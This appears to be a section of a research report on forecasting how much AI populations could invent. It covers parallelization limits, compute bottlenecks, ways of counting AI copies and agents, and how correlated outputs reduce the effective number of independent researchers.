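Comparisons at equal compute usually measure how much a system achieves, not how quickly. The solitary net-maker could match a village of 800 but would need about 800 times as long. To predict how much AI will invent in a year, a forecaster therefore needs to know the total number of operations, how many of them have to wait for others, and how much of the work is not computing.

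### Steps that have to wait

Suppose a project takes one worker 1,000 hours, and a tenth of it consists of steps that each wait for the last. Any number of workers can share the other 900 hours. A thousand workers finish the shared part in 54 minutes, but the serial part still takes 100 hours. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the general rule:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

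where s is the serial share of the work and N is the number of workers. If s is 0.1, a thousand workers finish 9.9 times sooner than one, and even a million can't finish 10 times sooner. One worker who runs 1,000 times faster also speeds up the serial steps and finishes 1,000 times sooner.

| Workers | Speed of each | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 | ordinary | 100.9 hours |
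| 10 | 100 times faster | 1.9 hours |
| 1 | 1,000 times faster | 1 hour |

The project takes the same number of operations in every row. But the thousand ordinary workers are idle 99% of the time, and a developer who rents chips by the hour also pays for the idle time.

The idle workers could do something else. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law (1988) as the counterpoint to Amdahl's. Under Gustafson's law, people who get more processors can take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. If the serial part stays at 100 hours while the rest grows, then in 1,000 hours a thousand workers can do about 900 times as much work as one. A large population might therefore invent many separate things in a year and still be slow to reach the hundredth improvement to any one of them.

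Today's chips are better suited to running a large population than to speeding up one mind. Since the mid-2000s, chipmakers have gained performance mostly by adding units that work at the same time, because the speed of a single unit has risen slowly. Language models also write one token after another, which limits how much extra units can speed up a single copy. A developer with twice as many chips can easily run twice as many copies of a model, but can't easily make each copy think twice as fast.

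### How many researchers can work at once

Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that research can absorb only so many workers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

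Standard growth models put no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, even if they allow for duplicated work. With a duplication exponent λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would immediately produce ideas a thousand times as fast. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

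Trammell instead lets progress depend on whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology", his term for the tools and methods that let people divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. If the current tools can keep only 10,000 researchers usefully busy, a million researchers achieve no more than 10,000 do. He thinks these tools have historically improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually what limited progress. That could change if AI takes over research and the number of researchers grows very rapidly.

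The outcome then depends on how fast the tools improve. Many forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and progress keeps accelerating. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, Trammell's model gives the same result as standard models. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

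Nobody has measured which case applies. The limit may also tighten gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with suggesting that a growing population of AI researchers would first take the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further task would be harder to share. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. Trammell expects automation to speed up innovation a great deal and does not make that assumption.

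He also gives reasons why AI teams could raise the limit. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, by which the communication a team needs grows with the square of its size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. A thousand copies with a shared memory need only one connection each, though they still have to spend time reading. Trammell expects a large but finite one-time gain from such advantages. He adds that AI models, unlike human researchers, will presumably not leave to found competing companies.

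The main weakness of AI teams today is their lack of variety. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, the copies would have similar biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Bohr defended the role of chance in the theory, which Einstein never accepted. If the remark is right, fifty times as much thinking can produce less progress, which would be a counterexample to the strong claim. But it is only a remark, and it doesn't count against the weak claim, since one mind might be able to hold both outlooks. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can alter an artificial network far more than anyone can alter a brain.

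### Inputs other than compute

A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, whether one AI or a million are waiting for the result. Research can also need materials, laboratory space or data that nobody has collected yet. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's formula to science as a whole. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. The formula assumes that the remaining 60% takes as long as before, but better thinking might make some trials unnecessary.

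Benjamin Jones likewise finds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A cancer laboratory and a software company could therefore make very different amounts of progress with the same compute.

Even in AI research, where most experiments run on chips, total compute combines several inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats compute for training models, running them and doing experiments as three separate inputs, alongside human labour and data. Time is another limit. In *TasteVal*, the test of how well models choose experiments, each run allowed 40 hours of compute on a single GPU (a chip for AI work) within 120 hours of real time. However fast a model thought, it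 needed at least 40 hours to use all its compute.

Agents vary widely in how well they use a compute budget. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The hours they used had a correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the results, which for ten agents is no clear relationship. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research tasks on faster GPUs, its average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and attributes the result to how the agent designed its experiments.

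By contrast, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that when the same agent and model repeated a task, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This comparison is better than one between ten different agents because it holds ability fixed. But some of the correlation may arise because agents keep going when their search is going well.

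Some compute achieves nothing. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that when agents ran unaided, 52% of GPU time was used for necessary work, 22% was used for unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. These figures probably overstate normal waste, because the study kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

If AI companies had far more thinking but no more compute for experiments, their researchers might choose experiments so well that they needed fewer, or they might run out of results to think about. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%, companies use σ% more compute per worker. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, a shortage of one limits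 how much more of the other can help.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite results depending on which input they used. With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as we would expect of a substitute. But the largest models had also grown, so experiments near their size had become more expensive. With those experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

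We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

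Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a common formula for combining the two inputs:

pace of progress = [½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is compute for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ. K, L and the pace all start at 1. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much thinking there is. An Epoch AI post had borrowed a ρ of −0.4 from a study of American factories, which limits progress to about six times today's pace.

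Forethought finds such a low ceiling implausible and thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and the ratio of labour to capital in them typically varies only about twofold. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's compute came to allow fewer near-frontier experiments. These are good reasons to distrust the factory figure, but Forethought's range relies heavily on a judgement about how fast progress could plausibly go.

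Other forecasters set ρ to zero, which removes the ceiling. The pace is then proportional to L^α, where α (alpha) is the share of progress that comes from thinking. Ho and Whitfill put α at about a third, because compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a half. The table applies each estimate to a thousandfold increase in thinking with no extra compute for experiments. It ignores duplicated work and weights thinking and experiment compute equally, except for Ho and Whitfill's estimate.

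| Estimate | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| American factories (ρ = −0.4) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Forethought, lower end (ρ = −0.2) | 10 | 32 |
| Ho and Whitfill (α = ⅓) | 10 | none |
| Davidson and Houlden (α = ½) | 32 | none |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute (σ = 2.58) | 330 | none |

The estimates range from no gain to a gain of 330 times, so they barely narrow the question. They also describe a single moment, so a ceiling on this year's pace of progress may not hold next year. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that the formula leaves out accumulated ideas, which make the same chips and researchers more productive later.

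### More copies, faster copies or a larger model

A developer with spare compute can run more copies of a model, run each copy faster or train a larger model. These choices correspond to the collective, speed and quality forms of superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom expected speed to help most with work that takes a long sequence of steps, and additional minds to help most with work that divides easily. He thought a quality superintelligence could solve problems that the other two could not solve directly.

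In Davidson and Houlden's model, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies makes AI software improve 2.8 times as fast, while making each researcher think 30 times faster makes it improve 5.5 times as fast. Both changes add the same amount of thinking. The gains are far below 30-fold because the compute for experiments stays fixed. Speed gives the larger gain only because the model assumes a λ of 0.6 for parallel work, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for that value.

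The case for larger models starts from the fact that a developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies. In *Train Once, Deploy Many*, Epoch AI represents an AI system's output as

output ∝ I · T^c

where T is the compute for training the model and I is the compute for running it. The exponent c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling I doubles the output because twice as many copies do twice as much work. Doubling T does about the same because a better-trained model needs less compute for each task. A developer who doubles both gets four times the output from twice the chips.

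This contradicts the strong claim, because output depends on how compute is split between training and running, and on whether developers pool it. With c at 1 and ten units of compute, using five for training and five for running gives an output of 25, while using one for training and nine for running gives 9. Two developers who each have half the chips and train their own models produce half as much in total as one developer with all the chips. They could avoid this loss by sharing one trained model, but then every copy would have the same training, as in Trammell's team of Einsteins.

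Epoch AI warns that developers can trade off training compute against the compute used to run a model only within limits, often a few orders of magnitude. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work also fits ordinary production better than research, where copies may duplicate one another's work.

### One larger brain or many ordinary ones

Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about brains and AI, debated whether a very large model would be worth its cost. Cannell argued that the human brain is already huge for the amount of data it learns from, so a developer would do better to run a smaller model much faster and let it learn more. Byrnes replied that one human would far outdo a crowd of chimpanzees at science, even if the chimpanzees worked together at enormous speed. By the same reasoning, one model like a human brain scaled up three times might far outdo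 many models like ordinary human brains.

Cannell agreed that humans benefited from larger brains and longer learning, but thought the decisive change was language. It lets humans learn from a compressed record of earlier people's experience, whereas a chimpanzee learns from one lifetime, so the effective amount of data for humans grows with the population. He expected larger brains to bring new skills, but not automatically another change of that kind, and thought the biggest effect of digital minds would probably be raw speed. Byrnes asked why, if earlier brain growth had unlocked language, further growth should not unlock something just as new.

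Neither Cannell nor Byrnes has much evidence about minds larger than ours, since the step from chimpanzee to human is the only example of its kind. Cannell's explanation of that step is close to the collective brain account, but it doesn't require that there always be many learners, because a single system can learn from everyone's experience once it has been recorded. Byrnes's comparison counts against the strong claim, because a large enough crowd of chimpanzees has more total brain activity than one human and still won't do any physics.

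### Counting a better mind as extra copies

Most models of an intelligence explosion have to put the quality of AI models and the number of copies on one scale. Davidson and Houlden measure AI software in parallel copies. If an improvement makes models smarter, they ask how many extra copies of the old model would have sped up research by the same amount. They used small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity to estimate that doubling training efficiency, which lets a developer train a better model with the same compute, speeds up research about as much as doubling the number of copies twice.

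Their model also assumes that each doubling of copies makes progress 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. Doubling training efficiency counts as having four times the copies, so it makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Ten such doublings count as having about a million times the copies and make progress 64 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

This assumes that each further gain in quality is worth the same number of copies as the last, and that extra copies keep helping without limit. If Trammell is right, the second assumption is unrealistic for actual copies. But most of the million "copies" in this example stand for greater intelligence, which may not have the same limit, so the errors could partly cancel. In that case, the result is a reasonable guess about smarter AI but a poor guide to what a million literal copies of today's AI would do.

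Cunningham and colleagues use a similar conversion. They estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many AI benchmarks, is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies, and that doubling the training compute is equivalent to running two to four times as many copies. The upper end of that second range roughly agrees with Davidson and Houlden, and the lower end with Epoch AI, but the figures come from older models and combine separate studies of different tasks.

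In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects the conversion because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, which he finds implausible. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. More copies speed up the AI tasks, but the human tasks still limit overall progress. With his value for how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half of the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold. If the AI could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. Better models raise this limit, but research output gets near it only if there are enough copies, or efficient enough ones, to do the work. Progress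 therefore keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of his simulations.

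## What should count as the size of an AI population?

Forecasters who treat a better model as equivalent to extra copies of an old one need a way to count copies. People are easy to count because each person has one brain and one memory. AI developers can use the same chips to run a thousand fast copies or hundreds of thousands of slow ones, and they decide how much the copies share. Estimates of how many workers an AI company could run on the same hardware therefore differ by a factor of hundreds.

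### Three counts of one company's workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do. It first estimated how many tokens a day GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could produce. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic, roughly 4 billion messages a day, suggested about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

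The second step was to decide how many tokens a day count as one worker. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a study by the AI evaluator METR found that GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Matching a person's daily output could therefore take as many as 8 million tokens. An older method divides a company's compute by that of a human brain, which Epoch AI puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

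| What one worker has to match | Needed per worker per day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| A person's thinking, word for word | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| A person's finished software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain's computation | about 10²⁰ operations | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two methods into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It describes the brain-based count as around 500 times smaller, but 7 million is only 70 times the brain-based count of 100,000. Part of that gap comes from working hours, because the brains run day and night while the workers work eight hours a day. On the workers' schedule, the chips would match about 350,000 brains.

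Counting word for word assumes that a token from GPT-5 does as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts this because GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. Counting finished tasks avoids this assumption, but the result applies only to the kind of software work that METR tested.

Dividing by a brain's compute is a crude version of the strong claim, because it treats an operation as equally useful in a brain and on a chip. Epoch AI's other figures suggest otherwise. GPT-5 probably uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so it needs between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for a software task that takes a person an hour. A brain performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, 6 to 360 times as many. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, though, and some tasks are beyond GPT-5 however many operations it uses.

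None of these methods measures how many different ideas the workers would have, since all 80 million could be copies of one model making the same attempt.

### Copies at a stated speed

A later Epoch AI report, whose method Li and Bye (2026) summarise in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counts running agents instead of human equivalents. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production, so the report estimates the number of chips from projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. It then multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page lists the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models.

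Agents can work nights and weekends, so these would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Changing the model therefore multiplies the headcount by between 11 and 58. It would be strange to conclude that switching to a more efficient model could make the world that much more inventive.

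Hours also mean little without a speed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. A more detailed table in the same forecast gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. That speed is about 32 times human speed if humans think at ten words a second, as the first estimate implies, or about 51 times at Epoch AI's 380 words a minute. Using ten words a second for both, the first estimate amounts to 50 million thinkers at human speed and the second to about 19 million.

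Dean also shows how a developer can run fewer copies of a model at a higher speed. The example has 1,000 specialised chips and a large model whose weights fill 5 terabytes of memory. At one extreme, each chip holds all the weights and the contexts of 440 copies, which take up another 11 terabytes. To generate the next token for every copy, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes. At 720 terabytes a second, it can do this 45 times a second. Together, the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens a second.

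At the other extreme, each group of ten chips shares one set of weights and serves only ten copies. The group can read ten times as fast as one chip and has only 5.3 terabytes to read, so each copy gets 1,350 tokens a second, but there are only 1,000 copies in total.

The fast copies think 30 times as fast, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens, because each time the chips read the whole model, they serve ten copies instead of 440. By Epoch AI's word-for-word conversion, the slow arrangement counts as 7 million workers and the fast one as about 490,000. The fast copies could still finish a project sooner if most of its steps depend on earlier ones. A developer can switch between the two arrangements without buying more chips, so the number of copies is more like a setting the developer chooses than a measure of the population's size.

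### What is one unit?

Suppose a developer has trained one model and uses it to run 50 controllers, which are agents that assign work to other agents. Each controller directs 20 subagents, and each subagent clears its context five times a day. Counting sets of weights gives one AI, counting each controller and its subagents as one AI gives 50, and counting running copies gives 1,050. The subagents also go through 5,000 separate contexts a day.

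All of these numbers are correct, and each is useful for measuring something different. The number of sets of weights shows how many differently trained models there are, the number of running copies shows how much work the models can do at once, and the number of contexts shows how many times the copies start fresh.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, define a unit as one active AI system with a specified model, set of tools, resource budget and way of recording memory and activity. They don't count machines, processes or individual requests to a model. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system, so the developer in the example has 50 units. Copying a model's weights or restarting a system doesn't increase the population unless it creates another active system.

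This fits the distinction between one mind and a population fairly well. A controller that can read everything its subagents find is one mind with many parts. But acting as one system is a matter of degree. If each subagent works for a week and sends back a single page, the controller never learns most of what the subagents learned, and the group is closer to a population.

Crawley and Tanaka want to explain how populations of agents grow, so they also require that a new unit can help add more units. That test is sensible for growth but poor for invention, because a laboratory could have a brilliant system that never helps start another one. A better test for invention is whether an additional system makes attempts that the existing ones would not have made.

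### Counting minds for moral purposes

The chips in Dean's example read the model once to produce a token for each of 440 copies. Data centres already mix the computations for many conversations in this way. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what this would mean if a language model were conscious. Even if one conversation run alone would produce a conscious mind, it is unclear how many minds hundreds of interwoven conversations would produce.

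Shiller draws on philosophical debates about personal identity to set out two answers. A cluster of chips can contain many interwoven minds on the first, and at most one on the second. Shiller finds both coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

Inventors don't need to settle how many minds are involved, because 440 conversations can produce 440 different designs whether they involve many minds, one or none. There can also be more minds than designs. If a thousand copies receive the same input and write exactly the same answer, they have made one attempt between them, but if each copy could suffer, there might still be a thousand sufferers. Similar opinions make people less useful to one another as inventors, but they don't make us care less about those people's pain. Counting similar copies as less than one each may therefore be right for forecasting innovation but quite wrong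 for deciding how much the copies' welfare matters.

### Effective population size

Because headcounts can mislead, biologists use the effective population size, which is smaller when a population loses variety by chance more quickly. Deffner and colleagues cite a survey in which the ratio of effective size to headcount ranged from 0.19 in a species of pine to 3.69 in a species of mosquito. The effective size of the human population is estimated at around 10,000, while the headcount is almost 8 billion.

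For skills and ideas, Deffner and colleagues look at how unevenly people influence the next generation. If the population stays the same size,

effective size = (N − 1)/σ²

where N is the headcount and σ² is the variance in how many learners copy each person. If a thousand people learn a craft from 50 randomly chosen teachers, the effective size is 50. Each craft has its own number, so a village could have an effective size of 50 for nets and 1 for boats.

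Effective population size may be the wrong measure for an AI population because it describes the loss of variety, and skill can improve while variety falls. *Effective Population Size and the Effects of Demography on Cultural Diversity* (Premo, 2016) reports simulations in which selection weakens the connection between headcount, variety and skill. According to the notes published with the simulation *Effective population size and cultural evolution* (2016), population size matters in Henrich's model because of the absolute number of learners who try to copy the best person.

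If everybody copies the one best net-maker, the formula gives an effective size of 1, whether there are 100 learners or 4,000. Yet in Henrich's model, with a skill of moderate difficulty, the 100 get steadily worse at making nets and the 4,000 get better. A forecaster who knew only the effective size couldn't tell these groups apart.

Effective size is not even a reliable guide to variety. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, a population whose learners strongly preferred rare variants had more variety but a lower effective size than one whose learners copied at random. Moving people between two groups raised variety in both without changing the effective size of either. When most people learned from close neighbours, the effective size was larger than the actual number of people, because no one could influence very many others.

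Deffner and colleagues argue that a population's effective size depends partly on who learns from whom. They say that the definition used by Henrich, Boyd and others, which counts everyone who shares information, is closer to what biologists call the breeding population. By this reasoning, connecting a million AI agents to one message board doesn't give them an effective size of a million, and if they all end up copying the same post, their effective size is 1.

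The general method is still useful. We pick one result we care about and work out how many independent members of an ideal population would produce it. For AI, the result could be the accuracy of an estimate or the quality of the best design.

### The effective number depends on the task

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each work on the same problem, and the quality of their results follows a normal distribution. The results of any two copies have a correlation ρ (rho) of 0.3, because the copies have the same training. We can write each result, in standard deviations from the model's average, as

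result = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Z

where S is a random part that all the copies share and Z is a random part that differs from copy to copy. The calculations that follow are this report's own.

If the developer wants an accurate average, the differences in Z mostly cancel but S remains. The average of n copies is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 copies this is 1,000/300.7, or about 3. Adding copies hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.33. The same formula gives the figure of 1.5 people for the unlimited guesses of one casino player, whose guesses had a correlation of about two-thirds.

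If the developer wants the best single result, S matters much less, because it raises or lowers all the copies together and is zero on average. The expected lead of the best copy over the average is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent copies. The best of 1,000 independent results is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above the average. With ρ at 0.3, this falls to 2.71, the same as for about 180 independent copies.

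The developer may instead need one result that is good enough to solve the problem. If that result must be 3 standard deviations above the average, 1,000 independent copies have a 74% chance of success. The correlated ones have a 32% chance, the same as about 280 independent copies. If it must be 5 standard deviations above, success is so rare that two copies seldom succeed together, so the correlation lowers the chance of success very little.

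| What the developer wants from 1,000 copies (ρ = 0.3) | Independent copies that would do as well |
|---|---|
| An accurate average | about 3 |
| The best expected result | about 180 |
| At least one result 3 standard deviations above average | about 280 |
| At least one result 5 standard deviations above average | about 950 |

With a million copies, the first number stays at about 3, while the second rises to roughly 25,000. The same set of copies can therefore count as a tiny population for estimation and a large one for search.

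These figures assume that the developer can recognise the best result and that results are normally distributed. In particular, the high figure for rare successes assumes that every copy has some chance of success. If training has left the model unable to produce the idea, a million copies will fail just as one would. This can happen even when the copies' ordinary results are only moderately correlated.

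Researchers have only begun to measure how similar repeated runs are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores of many agent configurations, each of which attempted the same tasks several times. It calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between configurations rather than chance differences between runs. The correlation was 0.394 across three tasks, after removing the differences between the tasks' average scores. With that value, the formulas make 1,000 runs of one configuration worth about 2.5 independent runs for averaging and about 105 for finding the best result.

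The correlation between runs' scores is a rough guide at best, since two runs can get the same score with completely different ideas. It also depends on what the study compares. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports intraclass correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 across models on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, but these measure how much of the variation in scores comes from differences in question difficulty. A question that is hard for everybody would lower a varied team's scores too, so we can't tell from these correlations how much the team would gain from its variety.

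### Is a second copy a second researcher?

Some models of an intelligence explosion assume that twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much research. Critics object that two copies have the same ideas, training and background, unlike two human researchers. They add that when a language model gets twice as long to think, its answers are usually nowhere near twice as good.

Defenders of the assumption reply that more thinking about one question is the wrong comparison, because the copies can work on different questions. They also argue that a copy could be worth more than a new employee. A laboratory that could duplicate its best engineer would get another excellent engineer every time, whereas one that hires has to go further down its list of applicants. The duplicates would start with the same knowledge, but they could learn new fields and come up with new ideas.

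The critics accept that the first few duplicates might be worth as much as the original. But if the laboratory replaced its whole staff with duplicates, everyone would have the same blind spots and probably nobody would point them out. The critics think scientific progress depends on collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people, and they doubt that AI systems will soon be as flexible as the imagined engineer.

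The formula for the best result can be used to estimate when each side is right. Suppose the engineer's results are on average one standard deviation better than those of ordinary researchers, and vary by the same amount. In a team of 100, the duplicates' best result will on average beat that of 100 independent ordinary researchers unless the correlation between the duplicates' results is above about 0.64. That threshold falls to about 0.52 for a team of 1,000 and about 0.37 for a team of a million. This is again the report's own calculation, and it assumes that the ordinary researchers are fully independent, which favors them. The advantage of a better researcher stays the same as the team grows, but the loss from similarity increases, so the same copies can be a good choice for a small laboratory and a bad one for an entire scientific field.

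How much a second copy adds also depends on the kind of work. If a laboratory has ten experiments ready to run, a second copy can take five of them and is worth about as much as a second person. But when the laboratory is still deciding which experiments are worth running, the second copy will often agree with the first for the same reasons.

Copies can become different by learning different things, as defenders say, but this takes compute, and nobody has shown how much is needed to turn two copies of a current model into researchers who disagree as usefully as two people with different careers. Until somebody measures this, treating each copy as a full researcher is more reasonable for work that the laboratory has already divided up than for choosing what to work on.

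### What to report instead of a headcount

When a developer announces "a million agents," outsiders learn very little about how much the agents might invent. They would learn more from six other facts.

| Fact | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Compute | Operations per day, with separate figures for training, running models and experiments |
| Speed | Tokens per second for each copy |
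| Distinct models | How many separately trained models there are, and how much training material they share |
| Correlation | How similar repeated results are on a named task, both within one model and between models |
| Memory sharing | Which copies can read which results, and how soon |
| Communication | Who sends what to whom, and how often |

Even compute needs a stated measure. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of compute, grew by a factor of 2.6. An estimate of the number of agents based on arithmetic alone would have missed more than half of the increase. Such a gap is possible because the speed of the copies in Dean's example depends on how fast the chips can read the model from memory, not on how fast they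 can calculate.

Memory sharing is easy to confuse with communication. Ten agents may have access to one another's notes but never read them, in which case they could still merge their work at any time. Another ten may keep their notes private but exchange long messages every minute, and may already have settled on a single idea. Experiments with people and programs have found that either too much or too little contact can reduce what a group discovers, so a developer who reports only that the agents "collaborate" has left out an important fact, which is how much they communicate.

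The number of distinct models can matter more than the number of copies. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 copies of a single model, and another runs 1,000 copies split evenly among ten equally capable models. If results from the same model have a correlation of 0.3 and results from different models have none, the first developer has the equivalent of about 3 independent copies for averaging, and the second has about 33. For finding the best result, the first has the equivalent of about 180 and the second more than 600. But real models are often trained on much of the same text, so their results are unlikely to be fully independent. The second developer also has to train ten models instead of one, which leaves less of the same total compute for running copies or improving each model.
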